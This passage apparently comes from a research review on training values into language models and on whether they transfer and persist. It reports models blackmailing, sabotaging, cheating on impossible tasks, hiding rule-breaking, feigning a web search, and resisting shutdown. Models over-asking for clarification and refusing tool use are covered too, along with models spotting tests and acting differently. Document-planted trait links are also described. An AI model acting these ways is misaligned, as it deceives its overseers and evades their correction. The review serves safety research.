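The pattern of spillover also depended more on the route than on the model. Any two of the four models had patterns that correlated at about 0.9 when trained by the same route, whether on preference pairs or on synthetic conversations. Between the routes, the correlation was only about 0.65, even for the same model. A developer who has measured a value's side effects with selected data therefore can't assume the same side effects with synthetic data. The routes also differed in training algorithm and starting model, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gap comes from the text.

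Developers install many values at once, so the values affect each other. Liu and colleagues trained the same Qwen model on 64 different sets of six values. They then inserted an answer that violated the set into a conversation, as if the model had already given it, and checked whether the model returned to its values. Models recovered better when the values in their set had similar internal directions (correlation 0.43). Similarity between the values' descriptions made no significant difference.

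Other evidence suggests that many values share a component, so developers may not be able to separate them fully. *Where do LLM values come from* (Sun, Conmy and Engels, 2026) ranked 265 values in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 at each stage of its post-training. Many of them moved together, in line with how readily the model refused requests. Olmo became more cautious during supervised fine-tuning and less cautious during preference tuning, although its developers had chosen the preference data with care. When the researchers rebuilt the test to avoid requests that a model might refuse, the values still moved together to some extent. A developer who trains a model to respect privacy may partly be training it to be more cautious in general.

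The same researchers tried to predict such changes from the training data alone. Text comparison failed on a dataset of faulty code, where it found only ordinary programming requests, while activations detected part of the fall in safety-related values. But for supervised fine-tuning in general, text comparison did better than activations, so the weakness Liu and colleagues found lies mostly in using bare descriptions. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, a related short paper on the preference-tuning stage, Sun, Conmy and Engels predicted the changes with a correlation of 0.74.

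Selected data can also change a model in ways that its label doesn't suggest. Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, built a separate training set for each of 15 values from four public preference datasets. Inducing creativity reduced refusals of harmful requests more than inducing violence or deception did. All 15 values made models more inclined to validate whatever the user said. But these models were also instructed in their prompt to express the value. In a finished Mistral assistant, training alone raised the average share of responses expressing the chosen value from 2.8 to 4.5 per cent, while training and the instruction together raised it to 48.8 per cent. The side effects may therefore come as much from the prompt as from the data.

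### Traits that documents tie together

Synthetic documents also have a precision problem, caused by the same mechanism that makes them useful. In the cheese experiment, documents linked one behaviour to a broader value, and training on the behaviour then brought out the value. *Behavioral Couplings* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2026) shows that documents can link a harmless behaviour to a harmful one in the same way.

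Researchers had a model write 1,000 documents about Ducky, a fictional character who explains science in the style of a playful rubber duck and discourages people from having human friends. After training on these documents, mixed with ordinary web text, the target models behaved as before. The researchers then fine-tuned them on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only the rubber-duck style, and the models began urging users to let their friendships drift away. They repeated the experiment with an alien who studies quantum mechanics in order to conquer humanity, and with a character who loves owls and acacia trees. Across the three characters and two models, the behaviour described only in the documents appeared in 23 to 93 per cent of answers. It never appeared in models fine-tuned without the documents.

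Ordinary testing would miss such a link. In the model the researchers examined most closely, fine-tuning on a similar but different behaviour, such as an interest in chemistry instead of quantum mechanics, produced the harmful behaviour in at most 10 per cent of answers. Links also form chains. When further documents described another character who discourages friendship and recommends whisky, training on the rubber-duck style produced whisky recommendations in 64 per cent of answers, though no document mentioned both. The researchers could prevent the unwanted behaviour by training the model against it beforehand, but they had to know what it was.

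These documents stated the links as established fact, which a developer's documents about good conduct would not do with a harmful trait. An unintended link is more likely. If a generator model nearly always makes its honest AI characters apologetic, later training on honesty could make the trained model apologetic too. Human writing also contains many such links, because characters in novels and memoirs have many traits at once, and a developer who selects those texts trains the model on all of them. With synthetic documents, the developer can at least instruct the generator to vary the other traits.

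### Finding or making enough text for each value

Liu and colleagues covered more values by generating data than by selecting it. To select data, they had a model judge 334,610 preference pairs from six public datasets against each of the 66 values, about 22 million judgements in all. About 275,000 pairs were relevant to at least one value. They wanted 4,000 pairs for each value, with no pair used twice, but found enough for only 49 values. The generator model produced 5,000 conversations for each of the 66.

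The gap is real, but its exact size means little because it depends on the quota. The researchers chose 4,000 pairs as the best compromise between the amount of data and the number of values, and a lower quota would have covered more values. The 66 values had also passed a filter that suits the synthetic route. The team started from 211 items and dropped any that a reader couldn't recognise in a single exchange, or whose opposite a model would probably refuse to write. The second condition ruled out items about extreme risks, such as refusing to help make biological weapons. So the generator covered every value on the list, but the researchers had already removed some of the hardest items. A developer who needs only good examples would not face the same refusals, because models refuse to write the bad examples.

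People judged many of the preference pairs, but models wrote nearly all the answers. The selected route therefore picked from text that assistants had already written, so this does not compare human writing with machine writing. Ordinary human writing could supply many honest opinions about a friend's manuscript, but very few examples of the values that only an assistant needs, such as treating instructions inside a user's document as information rather than commands.

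Even where selected text exists, the supply is uneven across values. Arora and colleagues found 66,509 pairs that differed in empathy but only 2,628 for discretion and 637 for violence. When people checked samples, they confirmed the intended value in 99 per cent of the violence examples but only 38 per cent of the empathy examples, perhaps because assistants are so routinely empathetic that readers no longer notice it. In about half of the pairs, the original raters had rejected the answer showing the value. The researchers reversed those pairs, so the model learned to prefer answers someone had judged worse, possibly for good reason.

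One advantage of selection was that the training left scores on standard question-answering tests almost unchanged. Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues had earlier made models warmer with synthetic data, which GPT-4 produced by rephrasing existing answers, and those models made more factual errors. Arora and colleagues suggest that preference datasets protect general ability because people built them to improve it.

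### What the author of the data leaves out

Synthetic data can cover any value a developer names, but it may cover little else. Baines and colleagues note that developers usually generate a whole set of documents from a single spec or universe context. Anything missing from that source will also be missing from the documents, unless the generator happens to add it.

Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (2026) gives examples of how this goes wrong. The company's interpretability team adapted the method of Li and colleagues to instill a short list of traits in its Gemini 3 Flash model. To teach what they called appropriate agency, the researchers wrote examples in which the assistant asked for clarification of unclear requests. Each example was reasonable by itself, but the model learned to ask for clarification all the time, even when asked "What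 is 1+1?". The examples contained hardly any situations in which asking would be wrong, so the model could fit them just as well by always asking.

This is a failure of precision that G would miss, because the model did acquire the intended value but applied it where it didn't belong. The cause was a lack of coverage. The researchers found that when every training question is a chance to show one of the chosen traits, many kinds of ordinary request never appear. Their examples also had no tool calls, and in some versions the model became worse at using tools. That made the results of a safety test hard to interpret, since a model that can no longer use a tool may invent a reason for not using it and appear to refuse on principle.

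The team's main remedy was to mix the synthetic conversations with conversations from Gemini's usual training. They also built a procedure for finding patterns that are not visible in any single example. One model reads batches of the data and lists recurring habits, and another counts how often each occurs. The procedure found habits such as opening with sympathy for the user's feelings or with a direct verdict on what the user had said, each in more than a fifth of the examples. When the researchers removed the examples that opened with a verdict and retrained the model, its use of that opening fell from 52 to 41 per cent. Its score on a test of whether it would endorse a user's delusions barely changed, so the researchers could not have detected the habit from that score alone.

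They suspect that a bare list of traits is part of the problem, because the generator forces each trait into situations where it doesn't fit. The version of their spec that worked best also explained how to weigh the traits against each other and when not to follow them. The team didn't test this separately, but it agrees with the finding that explained rules work better than bare ones. Human writing contains situations that no developer planned for, and this variety may be its main advantage.

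### How much text each route needs

The amounts of text differ by several orders of magnitude, partly because the aims differ.

| Work | Aim | Text used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, selected | One value | 4,000 preference pairs |
| Arora and colleagues, selected | One value | 637 to 66,509 preference pairs |
| Liu and colleagues, synthetic | One value | 5,000 conversations |
| *Alignment midtraining for animals* | Compassion for animals | About 2,700 documents |
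| Li and colleagues | A spec on self-preservation | 41 million tokens of documents, plus 1,250 to 80,000 conversations |
| Jose and Stastny | One view of exploiting loopholes | About 200 million tokens of documents |

The selected and synthetic sets that Liu and colleagues used were about the same size per value, but selection gets harder with each value added. They needed a pool of 334,610 pairs to select 196,000 for 49 values, and the common values use up pairs that might have served rarer ones. The generator wrote 330,000 conversations for 66 values, and the next value would take about as much work as the last. Selection is therefore reasonable for a few common values but becomes impractical for a long list.

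More text doesn't reliably produce a stronger value. Jose and Stastny used nearly five times as many tokens as Li and colleagues, but their documents didn't prevent the misalignment they were meant to prevent. Arora and colleagues found that justice appeared in about half of the models' answers after training on 3,590 pairs for that value, while engagement appeared in about 2 per cent after training on 8,899 pairs. Some of that difference may come from the test, which asked for writing on political issues, where justice is a natural subject. But it also fits the researchers' suspicion that what a model learned in pretraining affects how easily it takes up a value.

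## Whether the behaviour carries over to real situations

The developer in the shutdown example cares about how a model behaves when it runs a hospital's appointments and an administrator decides to retire it. The model's answers to a questionnaire matter little to the developer. A trained disposition transfers if the model shows it in situations unlike its training examples. Transfer comes in degrees, so a test result is hard to interpret without knowing how much the test differed from the training text.

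Tests differ in how closely they resemble the training text. The closest ask questions much like those behind the text, as the textbook questions of Tice and colleagues do. Conversations on other subjects, or in another form, are less similar. Tests of the model as an agent are less similar still. In these, it reads files, sends email or runs code over many steps, and nobody raises ethics. Real user traffic is the least similar, since nobody designed it to test anything.

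The scale is rough, because a test can be near in one respect and far in another. Google DeepMind trained Gemini 3 Flash to have good traits using example conversations that each contained a single request for advice on a hard decision. It then chose four tests that each differed from the examples in some way. In the first, the model plays a therapist while another model plays a client with worsening delusions. In the second, the model has tools and a strong incentive to break a rule to meet a target. The third is the agentic misalignment test. In the fourth, an auditing model has five turns to get the tested model to violate one trait, and it adjusts the pressure as it goes. Some failures, such as giving in to a user's objections, only appear in tests like the last one, because the user needs a later turn in which to object.

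### Near-copies of a test, and advice to users

After Claude 4 models blackmailed people in the agentic misalignment test, Kutasov and colleagues first tried training on situations very like the test. Claude wrote tens of thousands of scenarios in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as sabotaging a rival AI. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts (30 million tokens) in which the assistant refused the unethical option. The model's misalignment rate, averaged over scenarios about blackmail, research sabotage and framing a colleague, fell only from 22 to 15 per cent.

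The same kind of scenario worked much better when the answers gave better reasons. The researchers generated new answers with an instruction to think carefully about honesty, rules and human authority, then removed the instruction before training. In one answer, an agent judged by a crude performance measure considers altering the data, calls that falsification, and decides to argue openly for a better measure. Training on such answers lowered the rate to about 3 per cent, and training on 85 million tokens of them lowered it to about 1 per cent.

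The team then built a dataset in which the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. In one example, the head of cyber defence for a power grid asks whether to let automated systems disrupt more than 10 per cent of the network without human approval. Claude declines to pick a number, says the decision belongs to the operations staff, executives and perhaps regulators, and suggests ways to speed up approvals. Three million tokens of these conversations lowered the rate as much as 85 million tokens of near-copies had.

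Training on the advice also improved behaviour outside the test more than training on near-copies did. The model trained on the advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider set of failures. Kutasov and colleagues report that near-copies did not improve results on the held-out assessment. Anthropic had used near-copies in training Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Training on the test may therefore hide a model's misbehaviour without removing most of it.

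The advice dataset was closer to the test than its format suggests. The generator received a summary of the behaviour that worried the researchers, a model's willingness to take extreme action for its own interests. Many of the users it invented could reach a reasonable goal by breaking norms or getting around oversight. Claude also rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, and most of the effect depended on that step. So the experiment shows that good reasoning can carry over from advising a person to acting as an agent, but not that data that differs more from the test is better for that reason alone.

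The model also improved faster on the agentic tests when Kutasov and colleagues varied the format of its harmlessness training data. They added tool definitions and more elaborate system prompts to some of the plain chats, but left the users' requests unchanged, and the tools were never useful for those requests.

### Documents or conversations

Unlike an example conversation, which shows how an assistant acts, a document can also describe its character. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and fictional stories about admirable AIs, and its blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. The constitution doesn't mention blackmail scenarios and the stories weren't written about them, so the improvement had to come from transfer.

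Many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations. The narrator described how the AI set boundaries, dealt with self-criticism and stayed calm. Adding about 12,000 of the stories, or 30 million tokens, to the other documents reduced misaligned behaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't know whether the psychological theme was necessary or whether any stories about kind, ethical AIs would have worked as well.

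To test whether the document format itself mattered, the researchers had Claude write a question for each document that a lightly rephrased version of the document would answer. They then trained separate models on the documents and on the resulting chats. The models trained on documents recalled the constitution better and invented less about it. The gap was smaller on open-ended questions about values. The researchers suggest that models normally learn facts from documents, whereas a chat in which the assistant states unfamiliar facts might teach the model that the assistant makes things up.

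*Alignment midtraining for animals* reports a much larger advantage for documents. The researchers trained 8-billion-parameter Llama models on roughly 2,500 documents or on about as many questions and answers, all favourable to animals. Gemini wrote the documents from a template that assumed a well-trained AI assistant comes to care about other species without being taught to. A model then graded answers to 26 test questions, some about fictional species, on points such as whether they considered the animals' interests and avoided unwarranted certainty. The model trained on documents scored 77 per cent, and the one trained on questions and answers scored 40 per cent.

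The two models learned from different amounts of text, though. A model trained on conversations usually learns only from the assistant's replies, which averaged 74 tokens here, so the conversation model learned from about 0.19 million relevant tokens. The document model learned from 5.12 million, 27 times as many. Format and amount of text must both contribute to the 37-point gap, but the experiment can't separate their effects.

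The comparison with a control model is fairer. The researchers trained the control in the same way on documents about urban density, a politically similar subject. The model trained on documents about animals scored 56 per cent on the test of compassion towards animals, and the control scored 45 per cent. The animal-trained model also did better on a short test of compassion towards humans, although its documents never mentioned them. But the documents made no significant difference to its scores on tests of power-seeking, willingness to accept correction, or resistance to users who try to get around a model's safeguards. The spread of compassion from animals to humans would not be enough for a developer who wants a model to accept being shut down. All the compassion tests also used single questions, with no tools and nothing at stake for the model.

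Google DeepMind had more success with conversations. Training on example conversations improved Gemini's results on all four distant tests, while midtraining on documents improved most of them and often added to the effect of the conversations. The team had spent many weeks getting no benefit from documents, and had frequently damaged the model's general abilities. They suspect it helped to start from a model that had only been pretrained, because documents given to a finished assistant could erase the chat skills it had just learned.

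The documents reliably taught Gemini to name the traits. The team asked it questions such as "What are three important values?" and scored how well the answers matched their list. Midtraining raised this score much more than conversations alone did. But the early midtrained models could list the traits without showing them consistently in conversation. Similarly, Jose and Stastny found that their documents made models speak favourably of exploiting loopholes, as intended, but the models still became broadly misaligned when they learned to do it.

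Kutasov and colleagues offer some evidence that their models did more than memorise. Across many experimental models, those that recalled the constitution better also gave better open-ended answers and blackmailed less often. But the models were trained on different amounts of text, and more text could improve recall and behaviour independently.

They also found that, after training, models answered differently when asked "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". More text of this kind may not close the gap, since it remained when the example conversations contained careful answers in line with the constitution, and Claude Opus 4.5 still had it. This suggests that a model can learn a great deal about who Claude is without fully taking itself to be Claude. In the shutdown example, such a model might correctly report that Claude accepts being retired but give a different answer about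 itself.

### Where the documents made little difference

Tice and colleagues tested their documents on small models with written questions. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), researchers used the same documents to train a model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) in which AIs make good choices. In one, an AI monitor called Astra reviews another AI's code and is honest with its overseers. They trained a second copy on the same number of documents in which AIs make bad choices, and a third on neither set. All three then went through the same reasoning training on mathematics, coding and question answering. The researchers left out safety training to see the effect of the documents alone.

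The good-AI model did best on the questions from Tice and colleagues and the bad-AI model did worst, as expected. The gaps were smaller than in the original study because all three models already chose the aligned option much more often. The gaps were even smaller on the textbook questions, which resemble the documents slightly less.

The researchers next ran seven conversation-based tests. One used real ChatGPT conversations that had reliably led earlier models to deceive the user, and checked whether the new model's next reply was deceptive. Others measured compliance with OpenAI's Model Spec, willingness to remove safety checks, and blackmail. The good-AI and bad-AI models scored about the same on five of the seven tests. The good-AI model did better on blackmail, and the bad-AI model did better on a set of hard cases about human well-being. Both did at least as well as the model trained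 on neither set of documents.

The pattern disappeared in tests of the models as agents. One group of tests came from Apollo Research, an organisation that studies scheming by AI systems, and measured whether agents secretly break rules or underperform on purpose. The other group used impossible programming tasks, which a model can pass only by cheating. The good-AI model had the best score on two of these tests and the worst on another. The three models' average scores across all the tests did not differ significantly.

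Oddly, stories about bad AIs sometimes help. The researchers have no good explanation, but suggest that any text about AI misconduct makes the subject more noticeable to the model, which may then learn good conduct faster during reinforcement learning. If so, the models carried attention to the topic over to the chat tests, and the choices in the stories mattered little. Documents full of AI safety scenarios may also have made the models better at noticing when they were being tested, which the researchers did not measure.

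Baines and colleagues tested whether models would follow rules that they had read about but never seen applied in fine-tuning. They invented a charter of seven clauses for an AI dispatcher that assigns trading runs to ships' crews. One clause excludes crews that have already done three runs that week. The models read 190 million tokens of documents on the whole charter, then trained on worked examples that needed only five of the clauses. They learned those five perfectly, but so did control models that had never read about the charter.

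On the two remaining clauses, the documents raised performance from 19 to 53 per cent in GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, and from 26 to 37 per cent in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. These gains shrank when the researchers replaced every document that showed a dispatcher applying the two clauses with one that only described such conduct. So the models had learned partly from examples in the documents, not only from descriptions. In a second experiment, with an invented programming language called Python 4, the models made less and less use of the rules that appeared only in documents as fine-tuning on the other rules continued.

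### Why the results differ

The studies disagree less than their headlines suggest, because they changed several things at once.

| Study | Text | Training afterwards | Most distant test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kutasov and colleagues | Constitution documents and stories | General conversations | Agent tempted to blackmail | Rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent |
| Google DeepMind | Documents about Gemini's traits | Conversations that show the traits | Agents under pressure | Documents helped on most tests |
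| OpenAI | Scenarios in which AIs choose well | Reasoning tasks, no safety training | Agents that can scheme or cheat | No significant difference |
| Baines and colleagues | Documents about a charter | Examples of five rules out of seven | The two rules not in the examples | Rose from 19 to 53 per cent in one model and from 26 to 37 in another |
| *Alignment midtraining for animals* | Documents on AI and animal welfare | None before the main test | Single questions on unfamiliar cases | 77 per cent, against 40 for questions and answers |

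The amount of training data explains little of the difference between Anthropic's and OpenAI's results. Kutasov and colleagues cut the blackmail rate from over 60 to 25 per cent with a mix of just over 300 million tokens, and the rate was still falling at 350 million. OpenAI used 340 million tokens, though the two companies' models may not be the same size.

A difference in content is a more likely explanation. OpenAI's documents each present an AI with one choice, and many concern AIs with invented names. Anthropic's describe a whole character, with reasons for its conduct, and many are about Claude by name. The animal study supports this explanation, since documents that linked compassion to AI assistants made the model noticeably more compassionate than did documents about animal welfare that never mentioned AI. *Special Persona Training*, a progress report on an experiment by the research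 group Geodesic, reports only mildly positive results from half a billion tokens of stories about angelic beings, even when the prompt told the model it was one of them. But using the model's name can't be the whole explanation, because Kutasov and colleagues also got a clear improvement from just 14 million tokens of stories about AIs in general.

Training on good conduct after the documents also seems to matter. Li and colleagues lowered the misalignment rate most when they trained on documents and then on conversations about the same values, and Google DeepMind also used both stages. OpenAI deliberately left out the second stage, so its experiment provides little evidence about using documents to supplement safety training. Kutasov and colleagues got results after training on mostly general conversations, so the conversations don't always have to cover the same values as the documents.

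Another OpenAI experiment shows that the company's tests are sensitive enough to detect an improvement. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5 per cent of a model's reinforcement learning data with model-written conversations and rewarded the model for traits such as honesty and caution. The resulting model did better than a comparable model on 44 of 53 tests, by 9 points on average. These included tests of spec compliance, deception and scheming similar to those in the midtraining study. Even when the added conversations were all about health, the model's score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40.

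The same conversations produced no significant gain when the grader rewarded ordinary helpfulness. So synthetic text can produce behaviour that carries over widely in OpenAI's models, at least when a grader rewards the right conduct in it. Training only on text about good conduct has a weaker effect, and most of the evidence for that effect comes from one company's models.

Some of the remaining disagreement comes from the choice of tests. Blackmail is the only test both companies ran, and the results agree in direction, since OpenAI's good-AI model did better than the other two. OpenAI found no effect on cheating in code, and Kutasov and colleagues say their methods would not prevent such cheating if training rewards it.

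### What tests written by models can't show

Almost every result above comes from situations that a researcher or a model made up, and the models under test can usually tell. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, asked GPT-5.2 to sort records of its own behaviour into tests and real use. It labelled between 98.9 and 100 per cent of the records from each kind of standard test as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of real ChatGPT conversations. The model also reasoned about who was checking its work in 62 to 76 per cent of cases in alignment tests, compared with about 0.1 per cent of real conversations.

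Writing style alone can make a model think it is being tested. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that models were 13 to 27 per cent more likely to take a prompt for an evaluation when it was written the way AI researchers write. Even when the system prompt stated that the model was in real use, the estimated probability of a test stayed between 15 and 55 per cent.

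A model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* reports that in the original blackmail experiments, Claude misbehaved less when it said it was being tested than when it said the situation was real. A low rate of misbehaviour in an obvious test might therefore mean that the model is well behaved or that it has recognised the test. The model's reasoning doesn't always show which is true. When OpenAI examined a model's reasoning on Apollo's tests, the researchers found it hard to say whether the model believed it was in an alignment evaluation.

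Synthetic training text makes the problem worse, because the same kind of model often writes both the training text and the test. Claude wrote the near-copies that Anthropic trained on, and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions that Tice and colleagues used to generate their documents. A trained model may learn the conventions of invented dilemmas, such as one tempting email and one honest way out, which real dilemmas seldom follow. Published tests also end up in pretraining data. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this by using models pretrained before Anthropic released the blackmail scenario, but according to the news site Silicon Canals, Anthropic acknowledges that later models may have been trained on text about it.

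A made-up test also misses failures that nobody has thought of. Sheahan (2026) argues in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* that some of these appear only once a model has its full range of users. One example, which no standard test covered, was GPT-5.1's habit of using its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search.

Williams and colleagues propose replaying real conversations with an earlier model. They cut each one off after a user's message and have the new model write the next reply. This method correctly predicted whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common after release 84 per cent of the time, counting only kinds whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5. They also tried prompts that had caused trouble in the past, but these covered only some of those kinds. Where the old prompts applied, they were right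 54 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for the replayed conversations.

Estimates from replayed traffic can also be badly wrong. The method underestimated how often the calculator habit would appear in GPT-5.4 by a factor of 21. A million conversations will probably miss a disaster that happens once in ten million. An agent's work is also hard to replay, because the files and services it used have since changed. Few users threaten to replace the model they are talking to, so real traffic would provide almost no evidence about the shutdown example. For rare, high-stakes cases, a developer has to keep inventing scenarios and make them harder to recognise as tests. The UK's AI Security Institute has started on this in its *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), which collects records of its own staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Researchers can use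 these records to tell whether a model is suspicious of the task itself, which would also happen in real use, or only of the artificial setting.

The method would suit ordinary values such as honesty with users, and researchers outside the companies could try it. Williams and colleagues repeated their study with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, and in 64 per cent of cases correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more. OpenAI's test on deceptive ChatGPT conversations came close to applying the method to documents, but it used only conversations selected for causing deception. In that test, the good-AI documents were no better than the bad-AI ones.

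### Selected human text on the same tests

Models trained on selected human text have hardly been tested in situations far from their training. Tice and colleagues used written questions to measure the effect of filtering out AI discussion, and OpenAI's follow-up had no filtered model. Studies of human moral judgements have also stayed close to their training data. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) fine-tuned models on 3,960 human decisions about which patient should receive a transplant, and the models became up to 19 per cent better at predicting other such decisions. They more often chose the patient who drank less, as people do. *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* (2025) trained models on collections of moral judgements to state the relevant rule of thumb and predict the verdict, then tested them on the same tasks. Neither study gave the models tools or put anything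 at stake for them.

Selection has been tested a little further with chat data. In *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), a model reads a dataset, predicts what misbehaviour it will cause, and uses the predictions to decide what to remove. The researchers cleaned UltraChat, a large collection of conversations, and fine-tuned four models on what was left. Data cleaned this way added the least misalignment on a multiple-choice test, though an ordinary classifier tied with it for one of the models. It also did best when an automated auditor questioned GPT-4.1 after training. However, the conversations were written by models, and the aim was to avoid harm rather than to teach a value.

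Nobody appears to have used the blackmail test to compare a model trained on selected human writing with one trained on synthetic documents. A simple experiment would train two copies of a base model on 300 million tokens each, one on constitution documents and the other on people's accounts of giving up power or accepting a loss (about 3,000 memoirs at 100,000 tokens a book). Both would then get the same post-training and agent tests.

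The animal study gives a reason to expect the human text to do worse, because documents had more effect when they tied the value to AI assistants, which memoirs never do. On the other hand, Kutasov and colleagues wrote their stories to show a character's inner reasoning and how the character handles difficult feelings, because a model's idea of a character comes largely from human psychology. Memoirs also contain a great deal of human psychology.

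## Whether the behaviour survives later training

Persistence is the degree to which a model keeps a trained disposition through later training on other data. Developers usually train a model on documents about values before post-training, so a lot of training follows, and much of it rewards finished tasks and has nothing to do with values. In the shutdown example, an assistant might read thousands of documents about accepting retirement and then spend weeks being rewarded for keeping a hospital's appointments running.

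To measure persistence, researchers can give the same later training to a model trained on the documents and a control that wasn't, and see how much of the original difference between them remains. By this measure, Tice and colleagues' synthetic documents kept about three fifths of their effect through post-training, while their filtering of human text kept less than a third.

Later training can change a model's choices without changing how it describes its values, so the answer also depends on which of the two researchers measure.

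### How firmly a model holds an implanted belief

Much of the optimism about training on documents comes from work on facts. Slocum and colleagues trained models on documents that treat a false claim as true, then studied how deeply the models believed it. They counted a belief as deep if the model used it in related tasks, defended it when challenged, and represented it internally much as it represents true statements.

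Researchers implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta. The model that had learned to bake cakes at 450 degrees also used that temperature when it wrote code for a smart oven. The researchers then told each model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, but the models mostly kept to the implanted fact. They also kept to it through four turns of argument with a second model, often citing supporting details from their training documents. When the researchers put the false fact in the prompt instead of training on it, the model often gave it up under the same pressure.

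How deeply models absorbed a fact depended heavily on how badly it clashed with what they had already learned. They readily absorbed invented news from after the end of their training data, such as a report that Indonesia had withdrawn its application to join the BRICS group of countries. They were much less consistent about the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The trained model applied this law when solving physics problems, but identified it as false when the researchers had the model criticise a text containing it.

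The researchers also trained simple classifiers on a smaller model's activations to tell implanted falsehoods from truths. The classifiers caught most of the falsehoods and missed only the most plausible ones. They may have detected traces of the synthetic documents' style, which used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, rather than signs that the model disbelieved the falsehoods.

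These results are encouraging, but they concern isolated facts, and the researchers say that values may be different. The challenges also came through prompts and conversation, which leave the model's weights unchanged, so a belief that withstood them may still not survive further training.

### A few later examples against the documents

Baines and colleagues tested this with their AI dispatcher for trading ships. Each problem lists the crews' skills, recent work and prices. The dispatcher could be motivated to follow the Charter, a set of rules about qualifications and fair turns that never mentions cost, or to choose the cheapest crew, a motive the researchers call Coin. They trained one copy of GLM-4.5-Air on documents about Charter-following dispatchers, another on documents about profit-seeking ones, and a control on ordinary text. Midtraining used 190 million tokens per copy, and half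 of the tokens for the first two copies were ordinary text.

All three models then had the same basic training as assistants, followed by training on 8,192 worked dispatch problems. In these problems, the right crew under the Charter was always also the cheapest, and the answer usually just named that crew. The examples therefore taught the task without showing whether the choice was based on the Charter or on price. The researchers then tested the models on problems where the right crew under the Charter was not the cheapest and cost about one and a half times as much on average.

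The documents determined which motive each model followed. The Charter model followed the Charter in 90 per cent of cases, and the Coin model chose the cheapest crew in 92 per cent. The researchers then repeated the last stage of training after replacing 164 of the 8,192 examples with problems in which the motives conflicted and the answer favoured one of them. The table shows how often each model followed the Charter.

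| Documents the model read | All 8,192 examples fit both motives | 164 examples favour the cheapest crew | 164 examples favour the Charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the Charter | 90 | 13 | 92 |
| Ordinary text only | 37 | 5 | 77 |
| About profit | 5 | 0 | 38 |

After further training on 164 examples that contradicted the Charter, the Charter model's lead over the control fell from 53 points to 8. Using more documents hardly helped. With a midtraining budget of a billion tokens, the model followed the Charter in 17 per cent of cases instead of 13.

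The effect of the 164 examples is less surprising given that the other 8,028 fit both motives equally well, so only the 164 showed the model which motive to act on. A model that always picks the cheapest crew would get every example right, whereas a Charter-following model would get 164 wrong. The control's behaviour also changed a great deal after 164 examples in either direction. A real training set would probably contain many examples that clearly showed the intended value alongside a few bad ones.

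But mixed evidence also weakened the motives. In another version, a tenth of the examples fitted only the Charter, a tenth fitted only a preference for the cheapest crew, and the rest fitted both. No single motive could explain all the examples, and training on them removed most of the documents' effect.

The documents did provide some protection in a test closer to the shutdown example. Baines and colleagues repeated the self-preservation experiment of Li and colleagues, but reversed the answers in some of the example conversations. When Qwen2.5 had read the documents first, its misalignment rate was 6 per cent with no answers reversed, 31 per cent with 2 per cent reversed, and 67 per cent with 20 per cent reversed, which was about the original model's rate. Without the documents, the rate was already 65 per cent with 2 per cent reversed. Qwen3 reached its original rate only when 80 per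 cent of the answers were reversed. Li and colleagues had reported that misalignment changed less as more answers were reversed, but their results started from a much higher misalignment rate than they had found elsewhere in the same paper.

### Knowing the rules without using them

The Charter model that had begun to favour profit answered questions much like the one that still followed the Charter. Baines and colleagues quizzed both on the seven clauses, asked them to explain how they would pick a crew, and gave them everyday dilemmas, such as whether to order from a cheaper supplier when a fairness policy favours another. The model that favoured profit did about as well as the other, and was about as likely to say that it preferred rules to profit.

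When the researchers told a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to follow the Charter without listing its rules, the model's choices barely changed. Although it had been trained on many documents about those rules, it applied them reliably only when the prompt listed them in full.

Part of the explanation may be that documents teach conduct mainly by showing it. The documents had less effect once the researchers removed those that showed a dispatcher applying the rules. This was true of the two clauses that the later examples left out, and also when they tested all seven clauses with a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. That model followed the Charter in 65 per cent of cases with the usual documents and 37 per cent with documents that only described the rules, while the control followed it in 22 per cent.

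A rule can also fade when no later example contradicts it, as the Python 4 experiment showed. The documents taught eight rules, and the later training examples used only four of them. Before training on those examples, a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 followed the other four rules in 48 per cent of the test problems that called for them. After 1,024 examples, it followed them in 9 per cent. GLM-4.5-Air, which is much larger and had read more documents, fell from 75 to 50 per cent. Leaving the four rules out of the examples seems to have been enough to weaken them.

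The method of later training matters too. Baines and colleagues needed a model that could already reason well for a test with reinforcement learning, so they trained a base version of Gemma 4 on the documents and added the resulting change in its weights to Google's finished assistant. When this model learned the dispatch task from written examples, it followed the Charter clearly more often than a control did. When it learned by reinforcement learning, without reasoning first, the difference shrank to 8 per cent, and both models came to prefer the cheapest crew. The rewards didn't favour either motive, so this may have happened because comparing prices was easier than working through the rules.

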